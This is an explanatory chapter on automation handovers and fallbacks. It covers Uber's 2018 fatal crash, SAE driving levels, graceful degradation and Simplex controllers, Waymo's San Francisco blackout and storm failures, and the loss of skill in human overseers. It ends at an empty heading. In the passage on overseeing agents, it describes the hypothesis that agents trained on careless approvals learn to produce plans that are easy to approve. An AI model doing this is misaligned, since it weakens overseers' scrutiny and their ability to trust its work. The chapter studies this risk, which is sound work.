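On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

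| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None; the car was travelling at about 71 km/h |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
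| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software suppressed braking for one second and gave no alert |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the car's path | An alert sounded and the car began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road.

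The software suppressed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at a little under 30 km/h instead of 63. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

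The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to prevent the crash, since even the fastest average takeover in the 129 studies took 0.69 seconds. In practice, the design had no emergency handover, and the operator had to spot any hazard without help.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. They looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, and it gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash. A camera recorded where the operator was looking, but Uber rarely checked such recordings.

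The handover therefore failed at a different step in each accident. The pilots of flight 447 noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected but did not work out what was happening, so a louder alarm would not have helped them. A better explanation would not have helped Uber's operator, who could have understood the situation at a glance but was not looking.

### Who takes over at each driving level

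The engineering association SAE classifies driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For takeovers, the important differences are who watches the road and who provides the fallback when the automation can't continue.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | The system, under certain conditions | The driver, when the system asks |
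| 4 | The system, under certain conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system |

A level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and correct mistakes without waiting for an alert. People are bad at this kind of monitoring. A level 3 car lets the driver do something else but still relies on them to take over when needed, so it has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for a distracted person to respond. If it misjudges a hazard with high confidence, as Uber's software did, it won't send a takeover request.

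In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took over in an average of 2.14 seconds at level 2 automation and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. Drivers in the higher-level studies more often had another task to do, but they also tended to have more time to take over, so the shorter average doesn't mean level 2 is safer.

Carmakers have so far kept level 3 within narrow limits. Mercedes-Benz won German approval in 2021 for a system that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. China approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025, also with restrictions on roads and speed. In early 2026, Mercedes launched a revised S-Class without the level 3 system. Low speeds make takeovers easier because the car travels less far during the handover and needs less distance to stop. At 60 km/h, a driver who needs 10 seconds to take over covers 167 metres,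 a little over half as far as at 110 km/h.

### Better handovers and fewer of them

The most direct remedy is to warn people earlier. Many limits are predictable, such as the end of a mapped area or roadworks that other cars have reported. Uber's system handled these fairly well, sounding an alert before the car left its mapped route. If the operator did not respond, it sounded another and gradually slowed the car. The system gave the operator far less help in an emergency, even though there was less time to respond. For hazards that nobody can predict, Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles.

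Designers can also make the transfer gradual. A car could keep steering until the driver has looked up, taken the wheel and begun steering steadily. If an aircraft loses its speed readings, automation could hold a safe pitch and thrust while the crew works out what is wrong. Freezing the controls would not be enough. Just before flight 447's autopilot disconnected, the automatic throttle had reduced thrust to slow the aircraft, and the engines then stayed at a setting too low for level flight.

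A handover message should also give the reason for the handover, what the machine is still doing and what needs attention first. On flight 447, a useful message might have been "Airspeed unreliable. Stall protection off. Hold pitch and thrust." The computers already had the information for the first two statements. The message should replace less important alarms, because the crew already had more sounds and text than they could deal with. Nobody can know whether it would have saved the aircraft, but the crew would not have had to infer the problem from its consequences.

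Driver monitoring can show whether a person is ready to take over before they have to. A camera can detect closed eyes or a phone in the hand, but this helps in an emergency only if the system responds immediately. Uber's recordings could reveal distraction only after the trip, too late to prevent it. After the crash, the company added real-time monitoring and put a second operator back in the car. A level 3 car could also slow down or ask for the driver's attention whenever the driver would need more time to take over than the car's sensors allow. Zhang and colleagues advise against handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest mounted displays instead. Practice also helps, since drivers were a second faster at their second takeover. Zhang and colleagues suggest training drivers instead of designing new kinds of takeover request, which may shorten the average takeover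 time only slightly.

All these measures depend on a person responding in time. In a safer design, the machine deals with the immediate danger itself, so nobody has to take over suddenly. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changed, and to brake in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than 4 seconds before impact. At that point the car was about 80 metres away and needed less than 30 metres to stop.

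A level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without a driver's help. A person can still advise it, for example on how to get around a closed road, and can take a minute to understand the situation because the car has already stopped.

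## Designing systems that fail in stages

A level 4 car that pulls over when it can't continue has lost the ability to drive but still protects the people in and around it, which is more important. This is a simple case of graceful degradation, which engineers practised long before driverless cars existed.

### Ways to fail

Early computers broke down often, so in the 1950s and 1960s engineers looked for ways to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Their work became the field of fault-tolerant computing. One of its methods is redundancy, such as having three circuits do the same calculation and using the answer that at least two of them give. Redundancy hides a fault as long as enough good copies remain. With graceful degradation, a system that can't hide a fault gives up less important work to keep the rest going.

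The Apollo guidance computer failed in stages during the first Moon landing in July 1969. A radar was sending it unnecessary signals, which used up processing time that the landing program needed. The computer restarted several times, and each time, as its programmers had planned, it resumed steering and engine control but dropped lower-priority work such as updating a display.

Graceful degradation has several close relatives.

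| Term | What happens after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system moves to a state that causes no harm | A railway signal turns red when a wire breaks |
| Fail-silent | A part gives no output, so it can't give a wrong one | A flight computer shuts itself off when its two processors disagree |
| Fail-operational | The system carries on in full after a single fault | An automatic landing system completes the landing after one of its channels fails |
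| Graceful degradation | The system loses functions in planned steps | The Apollo computer drops display updates and keeps steering |

One system can combine these designs. Three fail-silent flight computers can make an aircraft fail-operational, because two keep working when one stops. But a person or another system has to detect that a component has gone silent, as Gan and Gan's example of the failed security scanner shows. A fail-safe design also needs a safe state to move to, such as a train standing still. An aircraft in flight has no such state.

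### From detecting trouble to returning to normal

A degraded mode is a planned state with fewer functions, which a system enters when normal operation is no longer safe. Suppose a breast screening clinic reads 200 examinations each morning with a tool that usually tags 57 percent of them as normal, and one day a new X-ray machine causes the tool to make errors. A well-designed clinic would respond in five steps.

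1. **A monitor detects trouble.** The tool normally tags about 114 of the 200 examinations, and chance alone should keep the number between 93 and 135 on nearly every morning. Today it tags 150.
2. **A rule selects a degraded mode.** The clinic decided in advance that an abnormal count turns the tags off.
3. **The system announces the change.** Every radiologist's screen states that the tags are off, why, and what to do.
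4. **Work continues with fewer functions.** Two radiologists read every examination without the tool, which takes longer.
5. **A test governs the return to normal.** The tags come back only after the tool has performed well on images from the new machine with known results.

The monitor in this example can work without identifying which tags are wrong. Like any other decider, though, it can raise false alarms or miss real changes. With limits of 93 and 135, it would raise a false alarm on about one morning in 370. Limits of 100 and 128 would catch smaller changes but raise a false alarm about once a month. The monitor should also run separately from the tool, so that one fault can't disable both. Commonly, the tool sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the monitor treats a missing signal as a fault.

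The condition for returning to normal operation should be stricter than the condition for leaving it. If a tool switches off when its error rate rises above 5 percent and back on when the rate falls below 5 percent, it could switch back and forth all day when the rate is near 5 percent, and staff would lose track of whether it was on. Requiring the rate to fall below 3 percent before the tool switches back on makes this much less likely.

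Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products lists ways a fallback can go wrong. It may start too late or fail to fix the original problem. If control passes to a person, the signal may be unclear, or the person may not know how to take over or what to do next. These are mostly problems with how the system announces the fallback. The announcement is easy to neglect because the system works without it in tests that don't involve people.

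### A simple controller behind a complex one

Some systems have to change modes within a fraction of a second. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, although it may be too complicated to verify fully. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can establish that it keeps the system safe. A small decision program monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when the system approaches a safety boundary.

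The boundary encloses the states from which the simple controller can still recover. For example, an AI model might drive a car, with a simple controller ready to brake in a straight line. At 110 km/h on a dry road, hard braking takes about 67 metres. If the decision program checks the distance ahead every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 3 metres between checks, so the switch has to happen about 70 metres from an obstacle. Because the distance alone triggers the switch, nobody has to detect that the AI model has failed to brake or work out why.

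The guarantee depends on the assumptions used to set the boundary. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 117 metres to stop. If it still switched to the simple controller at 70 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h. Setting the boundary for the worst road makes the car safer, but the simple controller will interrupt the AI model more often.

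Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the approach. Its normal flight control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a similar backup in Uber's test car, but Uber had turned it off.

Simplex is harder to apply to a tool that makes decisions about people. A hospital could let a language model suggest doses, reject any dose outside the range in a fixed table, and leave those cases to a pharmacist. This would catch a tenfold overdose but not a wrong dose within the range. For reading a mammogram, there is no simple program that anyone can show to be safe and no measurable boundary like a braking distance, so the fallback is usually a person.

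### A ladder for an AI decision tool

Most decision tools can have several degraded modes between working fully and not working at all. The table lists these modes in order for a tool that settles insurance claims.

| Mode | What the tool does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Full function | Settles the claims it is likely to get right | Decide the claims it refers to them |
| Advice only | Recommends a decision on each claim | Decide every claim |
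| Simpler model or fixed rules | An older model or a list of written rules settles the clearest claims | Decide the rest |
| Human queue | Sorts claims by urgency, if it can still do so reliably | Decide every claim, most urgent first |
| Stop | Nothing | Tell customers about the delay and handle emergencies |

A system doesn't have to go through its fallback modes in order, because the right mode depends on the fault. If the tool has lost its connection to the payment system, its recommendations are as good as ever, so "advice only" works well. If the tool has started making mistakes, the insurer should skip "advice only" and use the written rules, because wrong advice can lead people into errors they would not have made alone.

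Staff capacity also limits the choice. The invented office that referred uncertain cases to people received 1,000 cases a day and had staff to read 80. If its tool fails and every case goes to a person, the backlog grows by 920 cases a day. After two days it is 1,840 cases, or 23 days of work, even if the staff can still do the job without the tool. "Advice only" has nearly the same problem, since a person has to decide every case. If written rules could settle the 700 simplest cases each day, the backlog after two days would be 440, or five and a half days of work. The rules would probably make more mistakes than the tool did, so the office should use them only for decisions it can reverse.

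### The danger of a silent switch

Designers may see an advantage in a simpler model that can take over without anyone noticing. Microsoft's guidance says users may not notice an automated fallback if it differs little from the normal system. If they would notice, it advises designers to consider whether to tell them, and says telling them may be particularly appropriate when the stakes are high.

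People can need to know that a system has switched to a backup model even when they don't notice a difference. Two language models can write equally fluent answers and differ greatly in how often they are wrong. Suppose the main model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the backup makes 80, and reviewers catch half of the errors either way. The number of errors they miss rises from 10 to 40. Reviewers who aren't told about the switch will continue to trust the backup as much as they trusted the main model. If they knew, they could read more carefully, or their manager could send more cases to people.

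Researchers have not yet tested silent switches directly, but few physicians in the heart-sound experiment reported even a much larger drop in reliability, so people probably won't detect a switch on their own. An announcement can also get lost among less important messages, as happened on Air France 447. The system should therefore display the mode beside each answer and store it with each decision, so that the organisation can find and recheck the affected cases later.

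### When stopping is not safe

Stopping the system, the last step of the ladder, is safe only if nothing harmful happens while it is stopped. A tool that drafts letters can be stopped safely, but when a hospital turns off its system for ranking emergency patients, patients keep arriving and somebody still has to decide whom to treat first.

In automated driving, the equivalent of a safe stop is the minimal risk condition. SAE defines it roughly as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't complete its trip. A car might pull into a parking space or onto the hard shoulder, but a car with a serious fault may have to stop in its lane.

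In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has been pressing SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a fallback. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, Smith says it should arguably count as level 3. A level 4 car is supposed to provide its own fallback, but a car that stays in the road until someone answers is relying on a person, even though that person is in an office.

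The minimal risk condition also concerns one car at a time. A car that stops in a lane with its hazard lights on may keep its passengers safe. If 20 cars do the same on one street, an ambulance can't get through.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

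Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant, a staff member who can see its camera feeds, to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits at the junction for a reply. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer specific questions rather than drive the cars, and that the car's software can use or reject their advice.

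This arrangement worked for several hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But by evening, more and more cars were requesting confirmation, and replies took longer than usual. Waiting cars blocked junctions and added to the traffic. The table combines Waymo's times with those that the city's police, fire and emergency departments provided for the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

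| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
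| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a street near another fire; ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and starts parking or recalling its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

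Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. Over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour, not dark signals, caused some of the stops. SFMTA also accepts that it is hard to separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything.

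Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The same blackout brought a surge of calls to both the remote assistants and the telephone line, which were nominally separate protections.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Given the 7,000 crossings, that seems largely right. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution for any single car, but Waymo had introduced the practice when it had far fewer cars and had not adjusted it for a fleet that might meet hundreds of dark signals at once.

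Suspending the service did not solve the problem quickly either, since reports to the city peaked afterwards. An empty car still takes up road space and needs a clear route and somewhere to park. Stopping a fleet takes time and staff, so an operator has to begin while it has enough of both.

### How a queue grows

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly this kind of fallback can fail. Suppose 40 staff can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 2,400 in total. If 3,200 requests arrive each hour, 800 are still waiting after the first hour. The staff need 20 minutes to clear them, so the next car to join the queue waits 20 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give. After two hours, 1,600 requests are waiting and the delay is 40 minutes.

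The staff in this example are working as fast as before, and demand is only a third above what they can handle. Recovery is also slow. If requests fell to 1,600 an hour, the staff could handle another 800 an hour and would need two more hours to clear the backlog.

This arithmetic probably understates the problem, because waiting cars create more requests. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, and each blocked car may need help too. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then waste effort, since advice to the cars behind is useless until the one in front moves. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting requests can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would explain, though this was speculation about Waymo.

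The company in the example could prevent the backlog by having 54 staff instead of 40, helping them answer in 45 seconds instead of 60, or changing the cars' software so that they make a quarter fewer requests. Only the software change would still help if the next emergency were three times as large. An alert that sounded when the delay reached two minutes would also help, because managers would know about the problem after six minutes and could stop accepting new trips.

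Companies need few staff because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1 percent of the time, at unrelated moments. On average, ten need it at once, and 20 staff would be enough for all but about two minutes a day. If a blackout makes 300 cars need help together, the same staff can help only one in 15 of them at a time. The company could not predict this from years of good service, because its records would come from days when the cars' problems were unrelated.

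Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43. That figure doesn't show how many were available for San Francisco on the night of the blackout. A hospital or bank that plans to send its AI tool's uncertain cases to a few experts has a similar arrangement, and a software update or a sudden change in the population can make thousands of cases uncertain on the same day.

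### What Waymo changed

Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It also built a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo thus added a step to the ladder at which a fixed rule does the work that previously needed a person.

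This is a good remedy for the particular failure, but the cars will now make some crossings alone that Waymo originally wanted a person to check, and they will do so on the days when traffic is most disorderly. Waymo has some reason to think the checks added little, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. But it has not published figures on how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake, and outsiders would need those to judge the change.

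SFCTA reported that Waymo also told the hearing it had increased training for its emergency phone line staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have the capacity to respond faster.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address, but SFMTA wanted the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises with city agencies to test them. Smart Cities Dive quoted Koopman calling the failure "entirely foreseeable", which supports SFMTA's position. An inquiry by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that companies across the industry differed significantly in how quickly their remote operators responded and what qualifications those operators needed.

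### Fireworks and floods

The next large failure, on 4 July 2026, involved heavy traffic rather than dark traffic lights. Crowds gathered in the north of San Francisco to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars became stranded. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

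Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Koopman suggested two further reasons to ABC7 San Francisco. Many people in the area had lost mobile phone service, and a car that can't communicate can't get help. Even with a connection, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Nobody has established how much either problem contributed, but both are weaknesses of a fallback that depends on reaching a person. The president of the firefighters' union told KQED that the cars behind "turn into paperweights" when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do.

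Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as ordinary ones. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him as saying "prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches. Lurie and Waymo could both be right, since success at an event with good phone coverage and open roads doesn't show how a fleet will cope without them.

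On 18 November, a storm flooded parts of the city. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). This was closer to graceful degradation than the response in December, but several cars still caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

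Stopping on Oak Street protected the car and anyone in it but left everyone behind it worse off. Still, the car should not simply have driven on. Earlier in the year, a fault had let Waymo's cars in San Antonio drive into deeply flooded streets. A better degraded mode would have been to turn around or pull over before reaching the water, while there was still room.

Five days later, Waymo withdrew its cars in advance, pausing service across the San Francisco Bay Area from 4 a.m. on 23 November. Forecasters expected severe storms and unusually high tides, and officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The cars could return to their depots while roads were open and staff were not yet overwhelmed. Waymo lost the fares and its customers had to find other transport, but no cars needed rescuing from floodwater.

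Withdrawing robotaxis early works only if the operator has a forecast and customers have another way to travel. The December blackout came without warning, and an earthquake would too. SFMTA expects fires and damaged roads after an earthquake to make clear routes vital for emergency vehicles and evacuation. If many residents had given up their own cars by then, withdrawing the robotaxis could leave people unable to evacuate. To prepare, an operator needs cars that can get out of the way without human guidance, and a plan for which cars should keep running.

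## Keeping people able to do the work

Many fallback plans, including those for the screening clinic and the insurer, end with people doing the work without the tool. Such a plan fails if people can no longer do the work well, and they may have had little practice if the tool has run smoothly for years. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, but most measurements of it are more recent.

### Which skills fade

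Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review that similarly found people lose mental skills and skills requiring accuracy faster than physical ones.

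Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours' experience, in a simulator and took the automation away in stages. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On arrival, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets when flying by hand without guidance and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

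The pilots did worse at the thinking that hand-flying requires. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with no significant navigation error. Seven were at least two nautical miles out at the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing. The researchers also blocked the airspeed probes, much as ice did on Air France 447, and disabled the system that announces such faults. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Eight of them set it off at least four times.

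Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This could mean that following the automation closely preserves skill, or simply that inattentive pilots make more mistakes.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) is less reassuring about hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand and measured how far each strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, and a pilot's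 average error can grow a good deal before it crosses a limit like that. The long-haul pilots' larger errors may also come more from making few landings than from automation.

Pilots can be poor judges of their own skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. An organisation therefore learns little by asking its staff whether they could manage without a tool.

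### Skills that newcomers never acquire

The pilots in these studies had learned to fly by hand first. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots whose training puts less emphasis on hand flying. Someone who has used a tool since their first day at work may have no earlier skill to refresh.

The most direct evidence comes from programming. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who completed tasks with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test of understanding than those who did the same tasks without it. Developers who left all the coding to the AI learned least. This shows that people can finish a task without learning from it, but a single experiment can't show whether they would catch up over several years in a job.

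Some newcomers may not be hired at all. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. The review argues that companies which stop hiring juniors will have no senior developers in five to ten years. That overstates the case, since a 20 percent fall still leaves most of the juniors, and AI may not have caused all of it. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) says that using AI well takes engineering experience, which engineers have so far gained by doing the work themselves.

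Medical trainees could face the same problem. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that those who see too few ordinary cases never develop the quick pattern recognition that experts rely on.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The tool switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

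The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), but the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The study had no comparison group of centres without the tool, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors may have been tired or rushed, and doubted that such experienced doctors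 could lose a skill in three months. The patients also differed, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

Two details make a simple loss of skill a less likely explanation. After the tool was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, below their earlier rate without it. Such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points in trials, so something affecting all the examinations had probably changed, such as the workload or how the doctors searched. The doctors were also still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they were getting regular practice. If the tool caused the decline, it may have done so by changing their habits, for example by leading them to wait for a marker to appear. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

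A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
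|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a fall of up to about 5 points among the experienced doctors, not much less than the fall in Poland. It also tested doctors after the tool was withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital more during a long outage than when its tool fails for an afternoon.

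Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as a way to generate hypotheses. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and likewise concluded that researchers have not established the size or duration of the harm from relying on AI.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to AI agents do less of it themselves, so they lose the knowledge and critical habits they need to judge the agents' work. They then approve more of that work without proper scrutiny. If companies treat those approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

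The evidence for these steps varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who delegate a task lose skill at it, or never gain it | Measured in people learning to program; disputed among experienced doctors |
| Less skilled people catch fewer errors | Measured between groups, as when radiologists recognised bad advice on X-rays better than other physicians did; not measured in the same people as their skill fades |
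| People approve agents' actions less carefully over time | Measured within a session, in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands; not measured over months |
| Agents trained on careless approvals learn to encourage them | Inferred, partly from findings that people prefer AI models that agree with them |

Nobody has yet followed people who oversee agents over time by repeatedly testing how well they work unaided. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but it recorded their perceptions, and Gillen's pilots show how misleading such perceptions can be.

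Most of the evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who check an agent's work. An engineer who traces a fault through an agent's code is practising diagnosis and may get better at it, so the argument is strongest for people who approve work without examining it.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. The first step of the feedback loop has enough support to justify testing staff regularly, but the loop as a whole is still a hypothesis.

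### How much skill an organisation needs in reserve

Gan and Gan model what they call verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a particular kind of error without their automated checker. It changes as follows:

**next period's capacity = current capacity that survives + what new practice and training add**

Practice costs money, and it helps less when the checker works well, because the checker already catches most of what a skilled person would. An organisation that weighs this cost against the benefit will therefore keep less human skill as its checker improves. The model's numerical example covers three different checkers. In each case, the organisation goes through a long period without trouble, and then the checker fails.

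| Checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated from invented values. They aren't a reason to avoid buying a better checker, since over the long run the organisation with the best one misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15 percent. But the lower average includes a dangerous period just after a failure. If the organisation with the best checker kept enough skill to catch at least half of all errors at any time, its costs would rise by about 15 percent.

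Retraining staff after the checker fails takes time, so they need more skill beforehand than the work requires. Suppose they lose 10 percent of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to help. If the work requires a skill level of 1, they must start the first period at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to still have enough in the fourth.

An organisation can estimate its capacity by giving staff cases with known answers and no tool. The measure, from signal detection theory, is:

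**d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)**

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. Staff who catch 50 percent of errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work have a d′ of 1.645. They would need a d′ of 2.926 to catch 90 percent at the same false-alarm rate. When evidence comes from independent sources, the squares of d′ add up, so we compare the squares, 2.7 and 8.6. After we subtract 0.25 from each for what untrained people could detect, the staff need about 3.4 times as much trained skill to reach the higher catch rate.

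The model assumes that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. If a better tool makes an expert's judgement more valuable, as it might when the tool's output is hard to interpret, the organisation could have reason to keep more human skill.

### Ways to maintain skill

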